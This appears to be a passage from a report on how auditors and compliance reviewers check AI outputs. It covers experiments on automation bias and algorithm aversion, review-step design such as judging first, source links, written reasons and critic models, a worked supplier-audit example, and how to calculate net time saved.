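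The AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors as the teams without AI, even though both had the same papers and the same seven hours. Among the assisted teams, those that used ChatGPT more tended to find more errors, although there were too few teams to be sure. The data therefore don't support the explanation that the assisted teams made an omission error, in which they stopped looking once ChatGPT had given them a list of small problems. Another possible explanation is that prompting took up time that the other teams spent reading code.

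The teams in this experiment looked for errors in other people's work, so their task was closer to checking a client's model with AI help than to checking an AI summary. They used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are far behind current models, and received no reward for finding errors. A better assistant would presumably find more of the errors itself, but it is unclear whether the people working with it would then find more or fewer of the rest.

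In *Auditor Automation Usage and Professional Skepticism*, Peters (2022) predicted that financial auditors would use cues from automated tools instead of searching carefully for information, and so become less sceptical. He reports results in line with that prediction. Because his working paper dates from December 2022, it is evidence about automated audit tools in general, not about the language models that now write summaries.

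In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters proposed two experiments on whether using generative AI makes auditors less careful afterwards. Some auditors would have the AI complete a task on a bank's loan losses, and others would do it themselves. The researchers would then measure the auditors' motivation and the quality of their judgement on a later task. They chose a first task that the AI could do adequately without help, so the experiments would not test how well auditors catch its errors. A direct test of that would give auditors AI-written workpapers with known errors and count how many they found.

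### Rejecting correct output

The main evidence that auditors discount machine advice comes from *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022). An earlier draft, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, gives the study's design and figures.

The participants were 170 audit seniors from the Big 4, the four largest accounting firms, with about four years' experience on average. Each worked on a fictional audit of Heartland National Bank, which had to estimate its allowance for loan losses, the amount a bank sets aside for loans it doesn't expect to recover. If the allowance is too small, profit looks too high. Heartland and the audit firm disagreed about the value of the property securing the loans. Heartland had updated old valuations with two price indices. The audit firm had used the same two and a third, less favourable one, and its evidence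 suggested that Heartland had overstated its earnings by $28 million. Heartland's management was confident in its method and didn't want an adjustment.

The researchers varied two things. The firm's evidence came either from its own human valuation specialists or from an AI system called Amadeus. The reports were identical, and the case materials described both sources as approved and equally reliable. Heartland's own process was either structured, with detailed market data applied in the same way to every loan, or it relied on the judgement of loan officers and credit analysts. Each auditor then proposed an adjustment to Heartland's figure. The averages were:

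| How Heartland valued the property | Firm's evidence from human specialists | Firm's evidence from the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Market data, applied uniformly | $19.8 million | $11.2 million |
| Judgement of loan officers and analysts | $22.1 million | $19.9 million |

When the process used by the client, Heartland, looked objective, auditors who got evidence from the AI system proposed adjustments 43% smaller than those who got it from people. When the process rested on judgement, the source made no clear difference. This suggests that these auditors had no general dislike of machine evidence, but gave it less weight when it conflicted with a client process that looked objective.

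Heartland's structured process looked more solid but wasn't, because management could still choose which indices to use and had left out the unfavourable one. The auditors rated management's evidence more highly when the process was structured, regardless of who had supplied the audit firm's contrary evidence. But higher ratings went with smaller adjustments only when that contrary evidence came from the AI, so the auditors who discounted it stayed closer to the client's preferred number.

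The firm's approval of the tool did not prevent this. Auditors in both groups agreed to a similar extent that their firm considered their source credible, with average ratings of 5.9 for the specialists and 5.6 for the AI on a seven-point scale.

The statistical support is weaker than the gap in the table suggests. The 170 auditors are those who correctly answered two questions about what they had read. The researchers excluded another 29 who got at least one wrong. With all 199 included, the combined effect of source and structure is no longer statistically significant, even on the researchers' one-sided tests, which are easier to pass than the usual two-sided tests. Excluding people who misread the case is reasonable, but the result depends on it. Only 4% of the participants had worked with an AI system on an audit, and auditors who now use such tools every week might react differently.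 The published version reports the same general pattern, with smaller adjustments when the evidence comes from AI, particularly when management's inputs look objective.

Later work suggests that some of this reaction is related to how auditors see themselves. *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* (Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments with highly experienced auditors. According to *Study* (Moone, 2026), the researchers recruited them through several major audit firms in the Netherlands and had them work in person, with pen and paper.

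The auditors assessed a discount rate, the percentage a company uses to convert future income into its value today. Small changes in the rate can greatly change that value. £1 million a year for ever is worth £10 million at 10% and £12.5 million at 8%. Management had chosen an aggressive rate, one that made its accounts look better, and a valuation specialist told the auditors so. The researchers kept this conclusion the same and varied only how heavily the specialist had relied on AI to reach it.

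Before the case, some auditors wrote about their weakest professional skill and others about their strongest. Many had ranked data analytics and IT among their weakest. Those who wrote about a weakness gave the specialist's advice less weight when it relied heavily on AI, and also thought the specialist less competent, while those who wrote about a strength did not discount the advice. In the second experiment, auditors who wrote about their strengths gave AI-reliant advice more weight than a group who wrote about a neutral topic, their journey to work.

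Peecher and colleagues conclude that experienced auditors discount AI advice to protect their self-regard while their firms keep praising skills they lack. Because the writing exercise was randomly assigned, the experiments show that an auditor's state of mind can change how she treats the same advice, but not how much of the resistance in ordinary audits has this cause. Some auditors have good reasons to doubt a particular tool, and the researchers say they share concerns about bias and opacity. Their article gives the direction of the effects but not their size. As in the Heartland case, auditors who discounted the advice were more willing to accept management's aggressive figure.

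Auditors can also let a correct warning pass when no AI is involved. North Carolina State University (2025) describes an experiment by Xiaoxing Li and three colleagues on audit data analytic tests, which compare a client's figures with what the auditor would expect. The test in the experiment turned up a warning sign of fraud. Some auditors had developed the test themselves, and others had inherited it. According to AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests*, 54% of those who had developed the test said that more work was needed and took the matter to their supervisor or the company's management, compared with 26% of those who had inherited it.

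The researchers suggest that people feel less ownership of a test they didn't build. If they are right, this should worry anyone who uses central tools, because reviewers have nearly always inherited those tools, as in the Brightwell case. But a language model differs from a colleague's data test, so the effect may not be the same size.

Company executives, who receive audit results, don't seem to share the auditors' reluctance. Wisconsin School of Business' *Are Financial Managers Ready to Act on AI Audit Data?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 115 financial executives valued a fictitious company's patent after seeing their auditor's estimate. Each executive learned whether the estimate came from a human auditor or an AI system, and whether the company used human specialists or AI for its own valuations. Among those told that the company used AI, the final value was nearly 20% closer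 to the auditor's estimate when the auditor had used AI too, a difference of about $1 million.

### What may decide which failure occurs

The experiments with auditors leave out an important comparison between machine answers that suit the client and those that don't. In the Heartland and discount-rate cases, the firm's evidence always went against management. An auditor who accepted it had to challenge the client's figure, so discounting it was easier. Auditors might accept a convenient answer from a machine as readily as they discount an inconvenient one, in which case the same person would show automation bias or algorithm aversion depending on the answer. This is conjecture, but a researcher could test it by adding a condition to the Heartland case in which Amadeus supports the bank's own figure.

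A deadline might have a similar effect, because approving an output is usually quicker than challenging it. The Goulas, Commerford and Peecher experiments with teachers and auditors did not vary deadlines, so this is also conjecture.

Goulas and colleagues varied the direction of the error. In a test that combined the harsh and lenient cases, the effect of the AI label differed significantly between them, which is good evidence that direction can matter. It is not enough to conclude that auditors defer to strict machines and resist lenient ones, because a strict risk rating makes work for the reviewer, while a strict grade mostly harms the student.

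The evidence on task difficulty is indirect. The harsh AI grade had its largest effect on humanities teachers, at 0.53 points, and little or none on teachers of science and mathematics. Marking criteria tend to be looser in the humanities, so those teachers may have had less to base their own judgment on. But teachers were not randomly assigned to subjects, and the two groups may differ in other ways. In the Heartland experiment, auditors discounted the AI when the client's evidence looked firm. Reviewers may rely on the AI when they have little other evidence and disregard it when seemingly solid evidence contradicts it. Both experiments are consistent with this explanation, though neither was designed to test it.

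The effect of reviewers' experience is less clear. Peecher and colleagues recruited only highly experienced auditors, so their study can't show whether juniors would have reacted differently. Among the Greek teachers, the effect of the AI label didn't vary significantly with years of teaching. It was clear among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology, and close to zero in the opposite groups. Some of these differences could be due to chance, but they are still a reason not to assume that the most technically confident person on a team is the safest reviewer.

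What people know about a tool can also change how they use it. The Wisconsin experiment tested this for executives, who responded to the company's own use of AI. A study by Benjamin Commerford and Jenny Ulla found that a firm's description of how well an AI system adapts affects how much people rely on its estimates (reported in Gies Business, 2025). Giving auditors a chance to provide input can also increase their reliance, according to *Professional Judgment and AI Governance in Audit and Sustainability Assurance* (2026), a preprint that summarises a 2024 experiment by Commerford and others. The preprint adds that greater confidence helps only if it reflects a better understanding of the tool's limits.

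Researchers have tested the effect of a tool's past accuracy, but mostly outside auditing. The draft of the Heartland study reviews earlier experiments in which people predicted students' grades and preferred their own predictions to an algorithm's, even after learning that the algorithm was consistently more accurate. One explanation is that people expect a computer to be perfect, so they lose more trust in it after seeing a single mistake than they would in a person who made the same one. But a reviewer who sees months of correct output may just as plausibly start approving everything. The Heartland case can't show which reaction is more likely, because the auditors were given the same description of both sources' accuracy and saw no results over time.

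These experiments provide the least evidence about accountability. The teachers faced no consequences for a wrong grade, and the researchers who looked for coding errors became co-authors however well they did. A person who has to answer for a decision seems likely to check it more carefully, but she might instead decide that it is safer to follow a tool her firm has approved, because nobody is likely to blame her for doing so. Which she does may depend on whether her firm ever criticises anyone for accepting a wrong output.

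### Whether a person and a tool do better together

A firm that adds a reviewer to a tool wants the two together to do better than either would alone. Suppose a tool classifies 100 contracts and gets 90 right. The reviewer corrects four of the ten errors but changes six of the right answers to wrong ones. Together they get 88 right, two fewer than the tool would alone. If she had changed only two right answers to wrong ones, they would have got 92.

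The general rule is short. Let *a* be the share of cases the tool gets right, *c* the reviewer's catch rate (the share of the tool's errors that she finds and corrects), and *s* the share of its right answers that she spoils. Together they get this share right:

*a* + (1 − *a*)*c* − *as*

Review improves accuracy only if *c*/*s* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*), where *a* is the share of the tool's answers that are right, *c* is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and *s* is the share of its right answers that she spoils. For a tool that is right 90% of the time, *c* has to be more than nine times *s*, and for a tool that is right 99% of the time, more than 99 times. A reviewer who catches half of the second tool's errors improves accuracy only if she spoils fewer than about one right answer in 200. Algorithm aversion therefore reduces accuracy more as tools improve, even if reviewers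 are no worse at catching errors than before.

This rule treats every error as equally bad, but in compliance work some errors are worse than others. Suppose the four errors the reviewer corrects are risky suppliers that the tool rated "Low", and the six correct answers she changes are harmless suppliers that she sends to a specialist unnecessarily. Accuracy falls from 90 to 88, but most firms would accept six unnecessary specialist reviews to catch four risky suppliers. So the advice to count wrong passes and wrong failures separately applies to reviewers as well as to tools.

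The evidence that people and AI do better together is mixed. Brodeur and colleagues' summary of earlier research says that how people alone, AI alone and the two together rank depends on the task, and that the combination often fails to beat AI alone. People rely on the tool too much or too little, and so lose some of its benefit.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that varied the information given to professional radiologists. AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, but information about the case that the AI didn't have did.

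The researchers attribute the failure to radiologists giving the AI's predictions too little weight and treating them as independent of what they had seen for themselves. To see why independence matters, suppose that one control in ten is faulty and that a reviewer reads a page with a warning sign that is four times as likely to appear when a control is faulty as when it is sound. The chance of a fault rises from 10% to about 31%. The tool then flags the control because of the same sign. If she counts the flag as new evidence of equal strength, she will put the chance at 64%, although she has learned nothing new. That estimate would be right if the tool had found a different, equally strong sign on a page she hadn't read.

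Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless people can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to give each case to either a person or the AI, and rarely to a person with AI assistance. The FRC's contract tool already divides the work partly in this way, but in the FRC's board-minutes example, a person and a tool cover the same pages. The radiology result is a reason to test whether that combination does better, but not to expect it to fail, because an auditor who has read all the minutes can look up most disagreements with the summary, whereas a radiologist has to decide how much to believe a prediction.

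*AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them* (University of Michigan, 2026) describes a trial with 354 students in a large economics course. Teaching assistants could keep, edit or discard the feedback that an AI suggested on student essays. Students whose teaching assistants had used the tool revised their essays better than those who received feedback written without it, by about the difference between a student in the middle of the class and one at the 70th percentile.

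The teaching assistants agreed with 88% of the AI's judgements against the marking criteria and changed the other 12%. An override rate, the share of outputs that a reviewer changes or rejects, measures only how often people disagreed with the tool. The assistants may have been wrong in some of the 12%, and some of the 88% may have been errors that they missed. The override rate alone therefore doesn't show how important human oversight is, although the university takes it as a sign of this. Comparing assisted feedback with feedback from people alone also can't show whether the teaching assistants improved on what the AI would have written by itself.

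Writing feedback is also easier to share with a machine than looking for errors, because a teaching assistant can see a clumsy comment and improve it, while nothing prompts a reviewer to look for a missing carve-out. In the coding experiment, AI assistance brought no measurable benefit. Of the teams without AI, 94% reproduced the paper's results, compared with 91% of the teams with an AI assistant and 37% of the AI-led teams. The assisted teams did better than the AI-led teams and about as well as the teams without AI, except that they did worse than the teams without AI on major errors.

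Current models would probably do much better than 37%. Brodeur and colleagues call that figure a lower bound, and the AI-led teams didn't test AI alone, since people still wrote the prompts. In 2024, assisted teams had to do at least as well as unaided people to justify using the tool. If a tool becomes better than the people who check it, human review would be justified only if assisted teams did better than the tool alone.

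The Heartland experiment doesn't show which side of that line auditors are on, because a loan-loss allowance has no single right answer. Accepting the firm's evidence in full would have meant an adjustment of $28 million, and the auditors who received it from the AI proposed between $11.2 million and $19.9 million on average. If the evidence was correct, they made the result worse. But they might have had sound reasons to stop short of $28 million, and auditors who heard from human specialists did so too. A cleaner test would use contracts whose correct classification a panel of experts had already agreed on. It would compare the accuracy of one group of auditors working unaided, another group shown the tool's answers, and the tool alone.

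## Arranging the review step so that errors are found

A firm can change what a reviewer sees first, what appears beside it and what she has to write down. Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, combine several of these changes in a protocol for accountants. The accountant records her own estimate, reads the AI's output with its sources, answers written questions about it and signs a conclusion. The researchers haven't yet tested whether accountants make better judgments with the protocol.

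Most tests of the separate steps used people recruited online, who may check less carefully than auditors would. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was much weaker, or absent, in studies where experts did tasks like their own work. It suggests that online participants, who try to finish many tasks quickly, have little reason to review an AI's answer properly. An effect found in online tests may well have the same direction in audit work, but its size in those tests is a poor guide to its size among auditors.

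### Judging before seeing the answer

In Huang and colleagues' protocol, the screen hides the AI's output until the accountant has entered her conclusion, the main evidence for it and her confidence from 0 to 100. She has to consider the evidence herself instead of relying on the AI's answer.

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested how reading order affected 278 people who imagined buying products for a friend. Each participant read the seller's description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and four actual reviews, in either order, and rated the product after each step. The estimates imply that a summary moved attitudes by about 0.89 points on a five-point scale when read before the reviews, and by 0.39 when read after them. The reviews had about the same effect in either position. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even though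 the summaries sometimes influenced them more, so an audit reviewer may not notice how far an AI summary has swayed her.

Order mattered much less for favourable summaries. In the same estimates, the shift was 0.30 points when people saw a favourable summary first and 0.16 when they saw it after the reviews, perhaps because the seller's description had already made them like the product. A firm that worries mainly about lenient summaries may not get the full benefit of showing the summary after the evidence.

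In older experiments with mock criminal cases, wrong AI advice did more harm when people saw it before judging for themselves. *Judge first, then ask*, a second-hand account of newer research, reports a gain of 4.45 percentage points across ten datasets when people judged first and then reconciled their answer with the AI's.

A reviewer who records her own judgement before seeing the AI's output may still abandon it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, participants moved from their own assessments towards the AI's, whether or not this made them more accurate. The paper describes the effect as moderate, and it was stronger under time pressure. Huang and colleagues warn of the opposite problem, in which an accountant keeps a mistaken first estimate when the AI is right. The first entry is still useful as a record to compare with the reviewer's final judgement. Researchers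 make a similar comparison to measure reliance on AI. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, compares people's predictions before and after AI advice.

The time this takes depends on how much the reviewer reads before making her own estimate. Working from the full source means redoing the work. She can read the source's executive summary in minutes, but she may then agree with the tool only because both relied on the same few pages.

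### Source links and the search for omissions

A source link opens the passage behind a statement. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested links and explanations on 308 people, who answered hard factual questions with help from a fictional AI. The researchers varied whether the AI's answer was right, whether it included an explanation and whether it included three links.

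| What came with the AI's answer | People accepted it when it was right | People accepted it when it was wrong | Minutes spent when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.89 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.39 |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 1.05 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.44 |

When nothing was added to the answers, people accepted wrong ones more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Adding links reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by ten points, but people took about 30 seconds longer on each wrong answer and about 11 seconds longer on each right one.

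But people still accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers that came with links, and 189 of the 308 never opened a link. Links also made people more confident in their final answers, even when the AI was wrong. Some participants said the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible, so links may falsely reassure a reviewer who doesn't open them.

In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment, people who trusted the AI more used the underlying evidence less. The reviewers most inclined to accept a wrong AI statement may therefore be the least likely to check it. A firm could display the source passage beside each statement so that reviewers see it without having to click.

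Some errors are hard to see even then. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. This is the closest of these experiments to compliance review, although the participants weren't compliance staff. The table was on the same screen as the figure. People caught 82% of errors such as a mistyped digit and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of figures that broke the rules for valid values, although those rules were at the bottom of every screen. A reviewer who has a link to a figure's source still has to know whether it was the right figure to use.

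The link also has to be precise. Huang and colleagues searched 1,406 pages of three banks' annual reports for the sources of 18 figures. Their two search methods each ranked the right page first for 13 figures and in the top three for all 18. Because a page of accounts can contain dozens of numbers, the researchers recommend that each link also record the table, row, column, period and unit.

Links don't help reviewers find omissions, which may be more common than inventions. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites measurements of AI-written clinical summaries in which invented material appeared in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%.

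One of the written questions in Huang and colleagues' protocol is what evidence the accountant consulted that the AI did not, and vice versa. This question helps only if she has looked beyond the AI's citations. A firm could make searching the file a separate task, done with the AI's summary closed. The accountant would go through the contents page and write a line on what each section and annex found, then open the summary and mark anything missing from it. Searching the file for words such as "excluded" or "unable" takes seconds, but it misses findings that are worded differently or appear on scanned pages.

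Searching for findings that an AI summary left out takes longer than checking links, and it is uncertain how many omissions reviewers would catch. Participants in Kim's and Beck's experiments looked for wrong answers and wrong figures, which were visible on the screen. A firm can measure its own catch rate with seeded errors, by deleting known findings from summaries and counting how many of the deletions reviewers notice.

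### Confidence scores and explanations

According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), most remedies for over-reliance either make people consider the evidence for themselves or help them understand how reliable the system is. Confidence scores and explanations belong to the second group.

A confidence score is meant to direct the reviewer's time to doubtful outputs. Earlier work summarised in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that stated uncertainty can make people rely on AI less. Relying on it less improves accuracy only if people become more doubtful of wrong answers than of right ones.

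*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested the effect of showing people an AI's predicted probabilities, using questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. People who saw only the AI's answer corrected 27.5% of its errors and agreed with 62.5% of its right answers. Those who also saw the probabilities corrected 35.0% of the errors but agreed with only 55.0% of the right answers. They had become more doubtful of the AI's right answers as well as its wrong ones, and their overall accuracy was 47.0%, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the answer.

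Huang and colleagues advise against describing a percentage as calibrated unless someone has tested it on known cases. Their protocol instead lists missing information, unresolved assumptions and conditions that would change the recommendation. The list takes longer to read than a percentage, but it gives the reviewer something to look up. Reviewers can't rely on either the list or a percentage to reveal material that the tool missed.

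An explanation gives reasons for an answer, but the model may have reached the answer in a different way. Many studies before 2025 found that explanations made people more willing to accept wrong answers, although designers had hoped they would help people notice errors. Newer experiments with language models have mostly had similar results. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by almost five. Adding an explanation to links also undid most of the links' benefit. People accepted 68.2% of wrong answers shown with links alone and 76.9% of those shown with both.

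*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no meaningful gain in average accuracy from explanations of varying persuasiveness. With the explanations, people took longer to decide and relied more on the AI's predictions, and the increase in reliance was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted others' incomes and whether offenders would reoffend. AI-written analysis didn't significantly change their accuracy or over-reliance, whether they saw it all at once or in steps.

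The LSAT experiment is an important exception. When people saw the AI's explanations, their overall accuracy rose to 72.5%. They agreed with 89.2% of its right answers and corrected 47.5% of its errors, so they still missed more than half of the errors. The reported percentages imply that the AI was right about 60% of the time, so people who saw explanations did better than the AI alone, while those who saw only its answers did worse than it.

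The difference may arise because explanations of LSAT answers are easier to check. An LSAT question contains the material needed to test an argument, so a reader can see a bad step in the explanation. A factual explanation often adds claims that the reader can't verify without looking elsewhere. Kim and colleagues' results fit this account. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. One self-contradictory explanation included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share about half.

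A useful explanation of a risk rating would list the indicators, their points and the pages they came from. The reviewer could then add up the points and notice if a whole section contributed nothing. A paragraph about the supplier's "strong control environment" gives her much less to check and may persuade her to accept the rating anyway.

### Written reasons

A firm can require reviewers to write down why they accept or reject an output. This is a type of forced reflection, which researchers were already studying in 2021 as a way to reduce over-reliance on AI. The design of the review form matters because people notice whether accepting or rejecting takes less work.

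About half the participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment had to enter the right value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. The others only had to mark it. The first group rejected fewer figures, so they missed more real errors but raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared after statistical adjustment. The paper's abstract mentions only the missed errors, which makes the result sound worse than it was.

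A form that requires a paragraph to reject a "Low" rating but only a click to accept it would push reviewers towards accepting ratings that are too low, and missed risks usually do more harm than false alarms. The obvious remedy is to require similar effort for both choices, though Beck and colleagues didn't test this.

*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) argues that clinicians should explicitly confirm an AI's recommendation before it enters the medical record. It also notes the irony that hospitals want these tools partly because specialists are short of time. Huang and colleagues warn that such checks can become a formality. A reviewer can paste "I agree with the assessment" into forty forms without opening a source. The question "Which annexes contain findings, and on which pages?" is much harder to answer without opening the annexes, but answering it takes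 longer.

### A second reviewer or a second model

A second reviewer helps most when she does something different from the first. In a hypothetical example, 200 summaries each contain one serious fault, which is a wrong statement in 100 of them and an omission in the other 100. A reviewer who checks links finds 80% of the wrong statements but only 10% of the omissions, so she misses 20 + 90 = 110 faults. If a second person repeats the same check, the two together miss 4 + 81 = 85. If the second person instead searches the sources for omissions and finds 70% of them, they miss 20 + 27 = 47. These calculations assume that one reviewer's lapses don't make the other's more likely. In practice, the second reviewer may relax because a colleague has already approved the summary, which is a reason to hide the first decision from her.

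A senior colleague may help without repeating the review. Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* reports an experiment in which auditors' judgements depended on how sophisticated they thought a data analysis tool was. This effect disappeared when a supervisor expressed concern that auditors had been paying too little attention to evidence of misstatement. Such a warning takes far less work than a second review, but it might become less effective if the supervisor repeats it every week.

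A second model can compare the summary with the source and list possible errors for the reviewer. The model does this quickly, so most of the added time is what the reviewer spends resolving the items on the list. In Huang and colleagues' protocol, a model can also generate arguments against the accountant's own conclusion.

An AI critic can also mislead people when its explanations are fluent. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) evaluated an AI agent that could depart from a fraud classifier's verdict and explain why. The agent's coherent explanations created misplaced confidence and were not evidence of better judgement. Naito makes the related argument that when a person is accountable for the result, someone must verify the verifying model.

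How hard it is to check a critic's output depends on what it flags. If the critic flags a finding on page 56 that the summary omits, the reviewer can open page 56 and settle the matter in two minutes. If it flags no omissions, she can't confirm that there are none without reading everything. A firm can therefore use a critic to find possible omissions, but shouldn't skip a search because the critic found none.

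### A supplier audit with a finding in the annex

Castell Knitwear, an invented factory, sends a retailer a 60-page audit of its working conditions. The 44-page main text describes a daytime visit, when the fire exits were clear. Annex C contains notes from an evening visit. On page 56, the auditor records that two of the three top-floor exits were locked while forty people were working there.

The retailer's tool writes a summary of five statements, all true and linked to the main text. One is that the exits were clear during the daytime visit. The tool rates Castell "Low risk" with 95% confidence. The table is based on assumed review times of two minutes per page and one minute per link.

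| Arrangement | Would it expose the locked exits? | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| She reads all 60 pages and records her own rating before seeing the tool's | Yes, if she reads carefully | 2 hours |
| She records her own rating after reading a 5-page executive summary | No, because it covers only the daytime visit | 10 minutes |
| She opens the link behind each statement | No, because all five passages support the summary | 5 minutes |
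| She goes through the contents page and the annexes with the summary closed | Yes, on page 56 | About 35 minutes |
| The tool displays its 95% confidence | No | Seconds |
| The tool explains its rating in a paragraph | No, because the paragraph draws on the same passages | 1 minute |
| The tool lists the pages that contributed to the rating | Only if she notices that no annex is listed and opens them | 2 minutes, plus any reading |
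| She writes why she accepts the rating | No, because she can honestly cite the clear exits | 5 minutes |
| She writes down the findings in each annex | Yes | About 35 minutes |
| A second reviewer checks the same links | No | 5 minutes |
| A second reviewer reads the whole audit first | Yes, if she reads carefully | 2 hours |
| A critic model compares the summary with the five linked passages | No | 1 minute |
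| A critic model compares the summary with the whole audit | Probably, and she can confirm it on page 56 | A few minutes |

A rating based on the executive summary could do harm, because the reviewer would write "Low", the tool would display "Low", and the record would wrongly appear to contain two independent judgements.

The annex search and the full-text critic fail in different circumstances. The annex search would have missed the finding if it had been on page 29. The critic would have missed it if the conversion software had lost Annex C, but a reviewer who opened the original file would not. Using both takes about 40 minutes. Locked exits can kill people, so the retailer should still have someone read factory audits in full and keep the quicker combination for suppliers where a missed finding would do less harm.

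### Whether process controls should replace judgement of content

Naito doubts that better judgement of content is enough to catch errors, because even qualified people miss them. Lawyers have filed briefs that cite cases invented by a chatbot. In one American case, neither the lawyer who filed the brief nor the trial court noticed that citations were invented, and the court relied on them in its order. About one in twenty papers that passed peer review at two leading computer science conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that were probably invented. People also tend to miss rare errors, so the errors that remain when a tool becomes more accurate can be harder to find. Using AI to judge the content only gives people another output to verify.

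Naito therefore proposes that institutions such as patent offices decide how much material to admit for review without judging its content. They would count features such as pages, claims and references, and limit the total load. Anyone can prove and correct a wrong count, which is much harder with a wrong judgement.

A firm could extend this reasoning and replace its reviewers' judgement with process controls. It would certify the tool, confirm that every page reached it, test that the links open, log each step and then act on the rating. Naito's design doesn't go this far, because people still judge the content of everything admitted for review.

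The invented citations give less support for replacing judgement than they seem to. Anyone can look up a cited case, so these failures suggest that nobody did, not that lawyers can't tell a real case from an invented one. Requiring someone to open every citation would have caught many of the invented ones. This is a process control, but it works by making a person look at the content.

Controls also can't replace judgement about what matters. Software could detect that no statement in Castell's summary cites Annex C and withhold the rating until someone had opened the annex, but a person still has to recognise that locked exits are more serious than an out-of-date training register. Naito similarly concedes that submitters will eventually learn to game every countable feature, and that people will be able to assess the remaining differences only by judging the content.

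Naito's argument applies to institutions where anyone can submit, so submissions can grow faster than the staff. It excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, because the hospital controls the caseload. An audit firm chooses its clients, and a retailer chooses its suppliers, so both are closer to the hospital.

The argument does apply to a firm whose only safeguard is telling reviewers to read carefully. Software can check that all 60 pages reached the tool, that every annex has an entry and that each link leads to the right place. The reviewer can then concentrate on what the findings mean, if she has enough time for each supplier. The annex search at Castell takes 35 minutes, so a reviewer with ten minutes per supplier won't do it.

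## Setting caseloads and review time

A firm can set review times by working backwards from a promised time saving. If the tool is supposed to cut the work by 90%, a two-hour supplier review becomes twelve minutes. But the promise may cover only drafting time, and it may not include an estimate of the problems a twelve-minute review would miss.

### What counts as time saved

The net saving is the time the work takes without the tool minus the total time it takes with the tool, from the arrival of the document to the finished result. Suppose an analyst needs 120 minutes to read a report and summarise it. With a tool, she spends 3 minutes uploading the file, 25 checking the summary and an average of 12 correcting it. She does almost no writing, but she still spends 40 minutes on the report, so the net saving is 80 minutes, or 67%. If a colleague later spends an average of 20 minutes per report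 fixing mistakes she missed, the saving falls to 50%.

Checking also limits how much time AI can save. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out this limit for GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks. On part of the test, a human expert took 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's version, while GPT-5 produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes. OpenAI's announcement that models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts counts only the model's time. If an expert reviews every draft, the work can be at most 3.6 times faster (404 ÷ 113.5, the sum of drafting and review time), even if all the drafts are perfect. If the expert also has to redo every draft that wasn't rated better than human work, the work is only 1.12 times faster. A quicker model would hardly help, because the 109 minutes of review would remain.

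Lijo argues that a time saving means little without the number of extra errors that get through, and divides the first by the second to find a break-even point. Suppose a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three more errors per hundred tasks. Then 18 ÷ 0.03 = 600, so the tool saves time overall only if an average error takes less than 600 minutes to fix.

In an experiment that Lijo reanalyses, consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes to solve a business problem, and 84.5% of them got it right. Those who had GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes, and 60.0% got it right. The time saved was worth the extra errors only if avoiding one wrong answer was worth less than about 47 minutes of work. GPT-4 is an old model and the researchers had chosen a problem it handled badly, so the result is weak evidence about current tools, but a firm can do the same calculation with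 its own figures.

A firm should get those figures by timing the work. In a 2025 study by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, experienced programmers' estimates of how AI had changed their speed were off by about 40 percentage points, according to Lijo. A firm should also compare total hours instead of averaging percentages. If a tool halves a 20-minute job and adds 20% to a five-hour one, averaging the percentages gives a 15% saving, but the total time has risen by 16%.

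### Deloitte's 71%

*RegAI*, a web page from Deloitte's Belgian practice, advertises a tool for processing regulations and company policies. For a life sciences and healthcare client that wanted an overview of local rules in the countries where it operates, the tool extracted a list of requirements from the documents, and people then checked the list. Deloitte reports an average time saving of 71% and says that checking the output took a quarter of the time needed to produce it by hand.

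Deloitte's claim at least includes the time spent checking. If checking took 25% of the original time and the total was 29%, the other 4% may have gone on running the tool or correcting the list, but Deloitte doesn't break it down. Deloitte, which sells the service, also gives no error rate, number of documents or timing method. It says that "regular manual checks" follow the extraction, but not whether they include searching the regulations for requirements the tool missed.

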